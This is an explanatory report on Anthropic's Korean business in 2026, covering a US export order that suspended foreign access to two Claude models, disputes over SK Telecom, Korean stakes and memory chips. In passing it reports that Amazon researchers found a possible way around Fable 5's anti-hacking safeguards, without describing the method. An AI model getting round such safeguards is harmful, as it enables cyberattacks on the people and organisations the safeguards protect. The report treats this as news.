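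The card estimates have a wide margin of error. Mobile Index bases them on a sample of 20–23% of Korean card payments and leaves out cash, mobile payment services and other methods. Large companies often pay software suppliers by bank transfer, so the estimates may not include what Samsung pays for 70,000 employees to have access to Claude. OpenAI's sales to large companies would be missing too, so Anthropic's lead in card payments does not show that it earns more in Korea overall.

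## Whether Korean users can count on access: the US order of June 2026

Korean customers use Claude on computers they do not control, under the laws of another country. In June 2026 a US order made two Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, unavailable to them for just under three weeks. Anthropic's other models kept working, so most Korean customers could carry on. But they had no warning, and Anthropic restored access to American organisations first.

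### Project Glasswing and its Korean members

Anthropic presented Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos, in April 2026. It could find flaws in software and write code to exploit them, according to 이 (2026), in *[K-미토스②] 앤트로픽이 당긴 방아쇠…막오른 국산 AI 보안 경쟁*. Anthropic therefore offered it only to selected companies and public bodies, through Project Glasswing, for defensive work.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, followed in June. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against its use for hacking. It lifted some of these safeguards in Mythos 5, which only approved organisations could use.

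On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in 15 countries to Glasswing, according to *앤트로픽, 미토스 참여 기관 확대…삼성·SK·KISA 포함* (최, 2026). The four known Korean members are Samsung Electronics, the memory chip maker SK hynix, SK Telecom and the internet security agency KISA. *美, 앤트로픽 '미토스5' 외국인 접근 제한…정부 "사실관계 파악 중* (서, 2026) names the same four.

SK Telecom announced its membership on 3 June and said it would use Mythos to check its core infrastructure and services for weaknesses. A flaw in its network could do a lot of damage because tens of millions of people use it. The company did not say which systems it would test first or whether the tests would involve customer data, according to 전 (2026), in *SKT, 앤트로픽 '클로드 미토스' 접근권 확보...앤트로픽 '글래스윙' 참여*. SK Telecom told Digital Today that it was testing under "strict regulations and management guidelines".

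The Korean members had the model for only about ten days before the US order, and Financial News, a Korean business daily, reported that they had hardly begun using it in earnest. The order therefore mainly deprived them of help they were expecting.

### From Fable 5's release to its return

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm in Washington (6:21 am on Saturday in Seoul), it received a letter from the US Commerce Department, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to export either model or to give any foreign person access (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

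The order did not forbid Americans to use the models. Anthropic cut off all customers because it could not check their nationality in real time and had only about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. An email address and a payment card don't show a customer's nationality, and colleagues of several nationalities may share one company account. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic apologised to customers, called the order a misunderstanding and said it was working to restore access.

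On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex to his letter, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The annex listed about 100 organisations, all in the United States, including companies that run or protect critical infrastructure. Tech Policy Press noted that the permission also covered their foreign employees. A Korean engineer at one of these organisations could therefore use Mythos 5 again, but KISA, a Korean government agency, could not.

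Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Customers in Korea and elsewhere | Approved organisations |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
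| 26–30 June | No customers | About 100 US organisations |
| From 1 July | Customers in Korea and elsewhere | Approved organisations, including foreign ones |

American organisations were thus only a few days ahead of foreign ones. But a Korean bank or hospital that needs the best available defence against hackers cannot assume it will be treated like an American one in an emergency.

### How an export control can reach an online service

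Export controls traditionally apply to goods, software and technical documents that leave a country. US rules also recognise "deemed exports". If a company in Texas shows a Korean engineer the design of a controlled machine, the law can treat this as an export to Korea, even though the design never leaves Texas.

The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular product, instead of publishing a list of controlled technologies as it usually does. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known case in which the United States used export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

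It is less clear that using a model online counts as exporting it. When someone in Busan asks Fable 5 a question, the model computes the answer in a data centre and sends it back, but the user never receives the model's weights. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog gives reason to doubt the government's legal theory. Anthropic clearly releases each answer to a user, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves, and the Commerce Department's export control bureau has said that merely potential access to a technology is not a release.

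The government can reply that a foreign agency that can put thousands of questions to Mythos gets much of what makes the model dangerous, even without the weights. This is a sensible reason to control access, but it doesn't settle whether rules written for machines and blueprints give the Commerce Department the power to do so.

On 18 June, members of Congress from both parties asked in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo (2026) whether the department had gone through the consultation and public notice that the law requires before it controls an emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

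The order also affected companies whose software sends requests to Claude. Greenberg Traurig warned that a foreign employee may use a controlled model indirectly, through a sales program or a coding tool. Software that automatically switches to the newest model could have stopped working on 13 June even if its owner had never chosen Fable 5.

Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next strongest model on general sale, stayed available. A Korean company could switch its software to Opus 4.8, though it might have to retest the software and check what it had promised its customers. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few Korean companies can have depended on it.

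### Washington's security case

Lutnick justified the order by citing the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. Both accounts can be right, because Lutnick named a type of danger and Anthropic wanted the evidence for it.

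The immediate trigger appears to have been a warning from Amazon, whose researchers had found a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards (Duncan, 2026, *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*, Washington Post). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Amodei had played down the problem and refused to fix it. He accused Anthropic of putting sales of a consumer product ahead of safety (Albergotti, 2026, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Semafor).

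Officials also said they had spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate and used export controls only as a last resort, according to Politico reporting cited by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Sacks denied that the order had anything to do with Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude.

The government's worry followed from what Anthropic had said about Mythos. The company had withheld the model from the public because of its hacking abilities, then sold the same underlying model with added safeguards as Fable 5. Any doubt about those safeguards therefore called into question whether Fable 5 was fit for general sale.

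Anthropic replied that the reported weakness was minor and that other companies' models already had the same abilities. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop almost all new releases of advanced models. According to Spencer Fane, more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a legal process with clear rules and technical evidence.

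A ban on foreigners was also a strange remedy for weak safeguards, since American criminals can exploit weak safeguards too. It made more sense as a response to fears of foreign intelligence services, but it was very broad even for that. KISA, which defends the networks of an American ally, came under the same restriction as the Chinese military.

### The disputed link to SK Telecom

Within days, reports appeared that a Korean company had contributed to the order. On 13 June Albergotti quoted one unnamed person as saying that the White House had acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. The source did not identify the group or explain how it got access.

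The Washington Post gave more details on 15 June, citing two unnamed White House officials. The government had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that were to receive Mythos early. Anthropic later disclosed that it had also given access to about 50 others. It took several days to name them, according to *Did the U.S. government's export restrictions on Anthropic's model involve a South* (Juwon Gyu, 2026), and officials began to consider export controls. The names included a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China.

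The Post did not name the company, but WIRED soon identified it as SK Telecom. *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials*, The Decoder's summary of the WIRED report, says that the White House told Anthropic to cut the company off and that Anthropic did so immediately. According to *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* (James, 2026), this happened days before the order of 12 June. SK Telecom would therefore have had access for little more than a week.

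Korea's three big mobile operators all denied involvement after the Post's report. LG Uplus said it had never applied for access to Mythos, and KT said an internal check had found nothing unusual. SK Telecom said that nobody had confirmed the unnamed officials' claims and that it had no links with China, according to 서 (2026), *앤트로픽 AI 수출통제에 韓 통신사 의혹…통신3사 "연관 없다*.

SK Telecom is the obvious candidate even without WIRED's sources, because it is the only one of the three known to have joined Glasswing. In the statements quoted, it denied ties to China but did not say whether it still had access to Mythos. Anthropic confirmed that it had quickly withdrawn the Korean operator's access, but this does not show that the suspicion against the company was justified.

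There is little public evidence of ties to China. The Decoder mentions the SK Group's large business interests there and a stake in the state-owned operator China Unicom, which it says the company held until 2009. A stake sold 17 years ago is weak evidence about who could use Mythos in 2026. The group's other business in China seems to raise the same question about SK hynix, but the reports single out only SK Telecom.

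The Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* notes that LG Uplus uses network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. That may be why some readers suspected LG Uplus first, but it had no access to Mythos, so it could not have passed anything on. US officials may have secret information about SK Telecom, but they have not published any.

The officials' suspicion, even if sincere, may have had little to do with the order. Duncan wrote that the administration had considered export controls over the Korean company but held off once Anthropic withdrew the company's access. The warning about Fable 5 came afterwards. Anthropic also told Semafor that the White House had not mentioned Chinese access in their talks about Fable 5 and the export controls.

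The most likely explanation is that the dispute over Glasswing's members made officials less willing to trust Anthropic when Amazon's warning arrived. The Post and WIRED both describe such a loss of trust. Anthropic's slowness in naming the additional members, which SK Telecom had no control over, could have caused that loss regardless of the Korean company's connections.

### What Anthropic's managers said in Seoul

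The Seoul press conference took place on 17 June, while both models were offline. Some outlets reported that the executives declined to comment on the order, but The Asia Business Daily quotes Ciauri as calling it "a limited case" that he expected to be resolved soon. He also said the order would not have a lasting effect on whether companies adopted Claude or how they judged the risk of buying from Anthropic.

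The same article says Anthropic avoided commenting at length, which explains most of the contradiction. Ciauri evidently gave a general forecast but did not want to discuss the causes of the order or the talks in Washington. One journalist could fairly report this as a refusal to comment, and another as a prediction that the interruption would be short.

Ciauri was right about the length of the interruption, since Lutnick lifted the controls 13 days later. He also seems to have been right about sales. The science ministry signed its MOU with Anthropic the next day, Samsung SDS became a strategic partner in July, and Koreans' card payments to Anthropic were far higher in October than in March. But the order changed how the Korean government judged the risk of depending on a foreign model for security.

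### Which Korean bodies regained access to Mythos

The science ministry said on 14 June that it was trying to establish the facts with Anthropic. The government discussed its response in a group led by the National Security Office, which advises the president.

On 1 July HuffPost Korea reported that Korean members of Glasswing were regaining access, and listed Samsung Electronics, SK hynix, SK Telecom and KISA. This is plausible for Samsung Electronics, SK hynix and KISA, because the US order is the only known reason they lost Mythos. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) also reports that both models were available to their respective users again. But neither article quotes a Korean member that had resumed work with Mythos.

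If WIRED is right, Anthropic had withdrawn SK Telecom's access before the order, so the end of the order would not have restored it. Anthropic would have had to readmit the company, presumably with Washington's consent. HuffPost Korea does not mention the earlier withdrawal. 이's article of late August describes SK Telecom as having taken part in Glasswing but does not say whether it still did.

KISA's access also matters to Korean companies, because the agency helps them deal with attacks. Its head told parliament on 15 October that the appearance of Mythos in April had shown that hacking with AI could become a reality (방, 2026, *KISA 원장 "AI 대전환 맞아 새로운 보안 위협 직면"*).

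### Could Washington cut off access again?

Lutnick ended the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models and address them. Anthropic also promised to let federal authorities test new frontier models before release, according to Bove. The company planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of weaknesses in a model's safeguards.

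These promises make it less likely that a model will become unavailable three days after its launch, because US officials can object earlier. They also give the US government more influence over what Anthropic offers abroad. If officials objected to a model during testing, Korean customers might get it late or never, and might not learn why.

No second US order cutting off foreign access to Claude appears to have become public by early December 2026. 이's review of the summer's events mentions only the June order, and Koreans' use of Claude kept growing at least until October. But *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, published by Just Security, notes that the US government did not publish the June order when it issued it. Foreign customers learned of the order because Anthropic announced it was switching off two models. A restriction on one foreign company,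 or on a model not yet released, could remain secret for much longer.

The US government can also influence access without a formal order. WIRED reported that Anthropic ended SK Telecom's access to Mythos because the White House asked it to. Anthropic does not always agree to such requests. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei had refused to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily before the government imposed export controls. But SK Telecom had no published decision to challenge, and neither Anthropic nor the White House publicly explained the suspicion.

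Anthropic's plan to run Claude in Korean data centres would not secure Korean users' access, because the June order applied to foreign users wherever they were. Sending a model's weights to Korea also looks much more like an ordinary export than answering Korean users' questions from a US data centre does, so the US government could find it easier to justify restricting a model hosted in Korea. Amazon and Anthropic could still decide how to comply.

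The Seoul office could not have prevented the interruption. Choi's staff can explain an order to customers and help them switch to another model, but only the US government can lift the order.

### What Korea has changed since June

The order strengthened the existing argument for Korean models, especially in cybersecurity. President Lee told officials in July that Korea should assume access would be blocked and prepare accordingly. He warned against letting another country guard Korea's security and then suddenly "open the door", according to 이. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported that other foreign governments also doubted whether they could depend on American AI.

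Science minister Bae admitted at the same meeting that Korea's own models were not good enough to deal with threats of this kind. He promised a specialised version of an existing Korean model, trained on security data, by the end of 2026. The ministry then invited companies to compete for state support. Two groups applied by the 26 August deadline, one led by Naver Cloud and the other by SK Telecom, which wanted to build a Korean alternative to the model it had reportedly lost access to. Naver Cloud's group won in September.

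The winner was to receive 256 of Nvidia's B200 chips for ten months. The ministry planned to publish an interim model after five months and then decide whether to continue. With a September start, the interim model would arrive around February 2027 and the support would run until about July. Bae will miss his target unless Naver Cloud is faster than the schedule requires.

The number of chips is also modest, about a quarter of what each team in the general foundation model programme is receiving. Bae himself pointed out a more basic difficulty, which is that Anthropic did not design Mythos only for security work, and its skill at finding flaws came with its general ability. More training on security data may therefore help a Korean model with familiar tasks without bringing it close to Mythos. This is one reason Bae also called for work on a more advanced general model.

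The ministry wants the security model to be open source, so that Korean security firms can build it into their own products and keep using it whatever the US government decides. Even a model much less capable than Mythos would be useful in an emergency if the firms had already tested it and connected it to their systems.

On 20 June, days after the order, Financial News reported that Korean security companies intended to build their own AI defences because they feared relying only on foreign software. Companies that use Claude for other work have changed less visibly, and Samsung SDS even expanded its business with Anthropic.

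## Who gains financially: Korean stakes, chips and fees

Koreans paid Anthropic more than 100 billion won by card in October 2026. Money also flows to Korean companies, which own shares in Anthropic and make much of the memory in the computers that run AI models. The memory business is by far the largest of these flows, but most of it would exist without Anthropic.

### SK Telecom's shares

SK Telecom invested $100 million in Anthropic in 2023, and the two companies agreed that year to develop a language model for telecom operators. SK Telecom bought another 157,189 shares in the first half of 2026, according to 성 (2026), in *'초대어' 美 앤트로픽 IPO 임박⋯SKT 주가 92% '껑충'*. At the end of June it held 3,860,330 shares, which its half-year report valued at 3.505 trillion won, up from 1.376 trillion six months earlier. The new shares accounted for 139.9 billion won of the increase, as 전 (2026) reported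 in *앤트로픽 상장 앞둔 SKT...지분 매각·AI 투자 재원에 달린 셈법*. The rest came from revaluing the stake.

Anthropic split each share into ten in September and listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November at $83 a share. It raised $81.3 billion, more than any company before it, ZDNet Korea reported. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day, so SK Telecom's stake was worth:

3,860,330 × 10 × $97.17 = $3.75 billion

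SK Telecom's stake was worth about 5 trillion won, according to *앤트로픽 상장에 투자자도 '잭팟'···SKT 지분 5조원, 아마존·구글은 479조원* (유, 2026). *Anthropic's record IPO* (Lee, 2026) puts the company's total investment at around $200 million, so the stake was worth almost 19 times what it cost.

Nearly all of SK Telecom's gain comes from its 2023 investment. The company paid about 890,000 won each for the shares it bought in 2026, or roughly $59 when adjusted for the split and converted at June's exchange rate of about 1,500 won to the dollar. Those shares had gained about 64% by the end of the first day. Its other 37 million shares, which apparently cost the original $100 million, were worth $3.6 billion.

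SK Telecom may not be able to turn its stake into cash soon. The terms for converting and selling its shares are confidential, 전 reported, and the share price is volatile. The price reached $115.10 during the first day, when the stake was briefly worth almost $700 million more than at the close. The number of shares is also slightly uncertain. Some reports put it at about 40 million because a clause in the 2023 deal protects SK Telecom when Anthropic issues new shares, but the company has not confirmed this.

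Reports disagree on whether SK Telecom wants to sell its Anthropic stake. In late October it ruled out a sale and said its aim was cooperation, according to 정 (2026), in *[앤스로픽, 상장] SKT, 지분가치 4.5조~6조..."지분 매도 없다. 협력 목적 커*. On 4 November its chief financial officer, Park Jong-seok, said the decision would depend on business links with Anthropic, market conditions and how much money SK Telecom needed for growth. Lee took this to mean that the company was weighing a sale, while 전 cites an industry source who says it is not considering one at present. Park explained only how the company would decide, so neither report is clearly wrong.

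SK Telecom's shareholders had already benefited by then, as its share price had nearly doubled between January and late August. An analyst at Yuanta Securities estimated in late August that the price reflected 15 trillion won for the telecom business and 4 trillion won for the Anthropic stake. On the day after the listing, shares in Anthropic's early Korean investors fell sharply. Analysts told Lee that investors had already priced in the listing and were taking profits on AI shares around the world.

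### Samsung, SK hynix and the smaller investors

Samsung Electronics and SK hynix acquired stakes in Anthropic in the funding round it announced on 28 May 2026. The round raised $65 billion and valued Anthropic at $965 billion, up from $380 billion in February, according to The Star's *Samsung, SK Hynix acquire stakes in Anthropic*. Anthropic called the two companies and the US memory maker Micron "strategic infrastructure partners" but did not disclose how much each had invested.

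| Korean investor | When it invested | Amount | Value at first-day close |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 2023 and 2026 | about $200 million | $3.75 billion |
| Samsung Electronics | May 2026 | reportedly billions of dollars | no figure |
| SK hynix | May 2026 | reportedly billions of dollars | no figure |
| LG CNS, through LG Technology Ventures | 2023 | no figure | no figure |
| Naver, through an outside venture fund | second half of 2025 | reportedly about 10 billion won | no figure |

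Korea Investment Partners, which helped organise Anthropic's hackathon in June, also owns shares, according to Newsway, a Korean business news site.

In its accounts for the end of June, SK Telecom valued its Anthropic shares at about $60 each, adjusted for the split. If the chipmakers Samsung and SK hynix paid a similar price in May, every $1 billion they invested was worth about $1.6 billion at the close of the first day of trading.

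None of these stakes is big enough to influence how Anthropic is run. Before the listing, Newsway reported that a price of $78 a share would value the company at about $1.4 trillion, which implies about 18 billion shares. Based on that count, SK Telecom owns roughly 0.2%. If Samsung had invested as much as $5 billion in May, it would have received about 0.5%.

### Why Claude runs on Korean memory

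A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the parameters involved from memory. If a model uses 100 billion parameters per token and stores each in one byte, the chip must read 100 gigabytes per token. The memory in an ordinary desktop computer delivers about 100 gigabytes a second, enough for one token a second. Nvidia's B200, the chip the Korean government provides to its model developers, can read about 8,000 gigabytes a second, enough for 80 tokens a second. In practice the chip answers many users at once and shares each reading of the parameters among them, but it also has to store and read all their conversations.

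High-bandwidth memory makes this speed possible. Manufacturers stack memory chips and place the stack right beside the processor, with more than a thousand data connections between the two. The stacks are difficult to make, and SK hynix, Samsung and Micron produce nearly all of them.

Demand has made the chip business very profitable. Samsung made a profit of $80.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, its fourth record quarter in a row, and the chip shortage is expected to last through 2027, according to Fortune's *AI's insatiable appetite for chips helps Samsung* (2026). SK Telecom's entire stake in Anthropic is worth slightly more than Samsung's average profit over four days of that quarter.

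Anthropic's contribution to Korean memory chip sales is hard to isolate because it rents most of its computing power. According to Lee, in *Samsung, SK hynix back Anthropic in $65B round*, it has contracts for 5 gigawatts from Amazon Web Services and another 5 gigawatts based on Google's chips, and it rents Nvidia chips from SpaceX. Data centre capacity is measured by electricity use, and one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. These suppliers and their chipmakers buy the memory, so much of the money Koreans earn from Claude comes through other American companies.

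By a rough estimate, the memory for those 10 gigawatts of chips could cost almost $10 billion. If each chip uses 2 kilowatts, including cooling, and has 192 gigabytes of memory, there would be 5 million chips with 960 million gigabytes in total. The assumed price is $10 per gigabyte. Micron would get part of that money, and the purchases would be spread over several years.

Anthropic's prospectus included computing and infrastructure among the planned uses of the money from its listing, Lee reported, so the company's demand for memory should keep growing. But if Anthropic lost customers to OpenAI or Google, those companies would need more memory instead. SK hynix's biggest agreements are also with other companies. In July, it and SK Telecom signed a letter of intent with Nvidia for more than $500 billion of cooperation on memory and AI data centres, according to *SK, 엔비디아·MS 등과 AI 동맹 확대…7500억달러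 인프라 협력* (박, 2026).

### Will Samsung make Anthropic's own chip?

Samsung could earn more from Anthropic if it also made the company's processors. Besides making memory, Samsung runs a foundry business, which manufactures chips that other companies design. The foundry business held 7.2% of the world market in 2025, against 69.9% for Taiwan's TSMC, and had lost money for several years, according to asiae.co.kr's *Samsung Foundry Likely to Win Anthropic "Claude AI Chip" Orders*.

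Hopes that Anthropic would order chips from Samsung began in May, when Anthropic announced its funding round and said that its three new partners' technologies were critical to the world's supply of "memory, storage and logic chips". Logic chips are processors, which calculate instead of storing data. Only Samsung, of the three partners, has a foundry, so Korean newspapers concluded that an order was likely. Saleem, in *Anthropic's Offhand Mention Of 'Logic Chips' Has The Korean Media Salivating*, advised scepticism and noted that the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek had just denied a similar rumour about Samsung. This was sensible, since Anthropic had only described what the three companies make and had not mentioned an order.

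*Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 2 July that the project was at an early stage and that Anthropic had not committed to a design. Two weeks later, *三星晶圆代工拿下Anthropic自研AI芯片制造订单，采用2nm工艺* (钟, 2026) relayed a Korean report that Samsung had won the order and would make the chip with its advanced 2-nanometre process. That report was probably premature, because in August, after Anthropic had confirmed that it was developing a chip, *앤스로픽도 AI칩 직접 만든다…삼성전자 2나노 수주 '촉각'* (조, 2026) still described Samsung as hoping to win Anthropic as a customer.

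By 12 October, Design & Reuse had reported in *Samsung Foundry to Manufacture Anthropic AI ASIC on 2 nm Node* that Samsung "may be on the verge" of a deal to make an AI chip for Anthropic. The US company Broadcom is reportedly designing the chip, and Samsung would make about 200,000 at first. Each would use 1,300 watts, for a total of 260 megawatts, less than 3% of the 10 gigawatts Anthropic has contracted from Amazon and Google. Because such projects usually run to millions of chips, Design & Reuse suggests that Anthropic is testing whether its own chip is worthwhile.

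Even a small order would give Samsung's foundry another well-known customer. Samsung could also supply the high-bandwidth memory, at least 192 gigabytes for each chip. How much Korea gained would depend partly on where the chips were made. HardverFokusz.hu's *Samsung 2nm-es chippel erősít az Anthropic* (2026) says Samsung would make the chip in South Korea, but 钟 points to the company's new plant in Taylor, Texas, which is due to start mass production in 2027. If Samsung used the Texas plant, it would still earn the profit, but the factory jobs would be in the United States.

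### A possible data centre in Korea

In July 2026 SK Telecom announced plans to build up to 15 gigawatts of AI data centres in Korea by 2035, starting in the south-eastern city of Ulsan, according to 정 (2026), in *韓, 아시아 AI 허브로"···SKT, 15GW 규모 AI 데이터센터 구축*. On 24 July SK Telecom signed an MOU with Anthropic on a data centre of about a gigawatt, so the dispute over the Korean company's access to Mythos had evidently not ended the relationship. Amodei and SK Group chairman Chey Tae-won posed with the agreement at President Lee's San Francisco summit.

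Anthropic agreed to take part in SK Telecom's project and discuss the details. 전 reported that by mid-November it was still unclear whether this had led to a contract for a fixed amount of computing power over a fixed period. SK Telecom was negotiating with three or four global companies, which it did not name. It wants to secure enough customers by mid-2027 and open the first part of the data centre in the second half of 2029.

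A data centre would bring Korea construction work, electricity sales and rent. Much of the investment would go on processors, probably from American companies, though with Korean memory. SK Telecom plans to raise outside money backed by its customers' commitments, and might sell Anthropic shares to help pay for its own part. If Anthropic's business weakened, SK Telecom could lose both a tenant and some of the money it had counted on for the building.

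### What Koreans pay Anthropic

Mobile Index estimated that Koreans paid Anthropic 108.6 billion won by card in October. At that rate, they would spend 1.3 trillion won a year, or just under $1 billion. SK Telecom's stake is worth almost four times that annual amount. Total spending is probably higher, because the estimate leaves out bank transfers.

Some of the money stays in Korea, because resellers such as Samsung SDS keep a margin and charge for installation, training and support. LG CNS has brought Claude to other LG companies and outside clients, and in October it became the first Korean company with "preferred" status in Anthropic's partner programme, Lee reported.

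Customers can also gain, because Claude Code does not need to save much time to be worth buying. If a programmer costs an employer $5,000 a month, the tool at Encar's price of $100 a month pays for itself once it saves 2% of the programmer's time, or about 50 minutes a week. There is no good evidence of how much time Korean companies save.

How much tax Anthropic pays in Korea depends on which of its companies records the sales. If Korean customers sign contracts with the Korean subsidiary, their payments count as its revenue. If they sign with an Anthropic company abroad and the subsidiary only receives a fee for marketing, most of the profit arises outside Korea. The subsidiary's registered purposes allow it to sell and license software, but they don't show which company signs the contracts. Larger Korean limited companies have to file audited accounts, so the subsidiary's accounts may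 show how sales are recorded once it is big enough.

The direct effect on jobs is probably small. Anthropic recently advertised in Seoul for a few sales and partner managers, and Samsung SDS and LG CNS may well employ more people to work on Claude than Anthropic does in Korea.

### Does Korea's position give it leverage?

On an optimistic reading, Anthropic needs Korea's memory chips as much as Korea needs Claude. High-bandwidth memory is scarce, and two of its three main makers are Korean companies that own shares in Anthropic. This is why Lim Jong-in, the Korea University professor, wants Korea to use its chip industry as leverage to keep its access to foreign AI models.

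The events of June 2026 are strong evidence against this. Anthropic had named Samsung and SK hynix as partners only two weeks before the US order, yet both companies lost access to Mythos 5 like everyone else and had to wait longer for it than American organisations. Anthropic may well have wanted to keep its suppliers happy, but the US government made the decision. Korea would have to threaten memory supplies to American companies in general to put pressure on that government, which would hurt Korea's most profitable industry and invite retaliation.

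The chipmakers have leverage while memory chips are scarce. Samsung can ask for higher prices, long contracts or a foundry order in return for supplies. But it will use that leverage for its own business, and a small Korean software company will not get cheaper or more reliable access to Claude.

On a more pessimistic reading, Korea is mainly a customer, and the gains go to a few large groups. Samsung, SK and LG all own shares in Anthropic, and each also supplies it or resells Claude. Smaller companies mostly just pay for Claude, while Korean AI developers such as Upstage have to compete with Anthropic for capital. But the gains spread somewhat further through wages, taxes on the chipmakers' profits and the national pension fund, which owns shares in most large Korean companies.

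The pessimistic reading is more accurate about who gains and how much influence Korea has. But the country as a whole probably does not lose money, since even a small part of the chipmakers' profits would exceed what Koreans pay for Claude. Korea would earn most of those profits whether or not its companies used Claude, so they are weak evidence of whether the Seoul office is good for the economy.

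To settle that question, Anthropic would have to publish its Korean revenue, including sales through Amazon, and the tax and wages it pays in Korea. The most useful figures on the supplier side would be the value of the Korean memory in the computers Anthropic rents and the size of any foundry order. A signed data centre contract would matter most for leverage, because Anthropic would then depend on a site in Korea for years.
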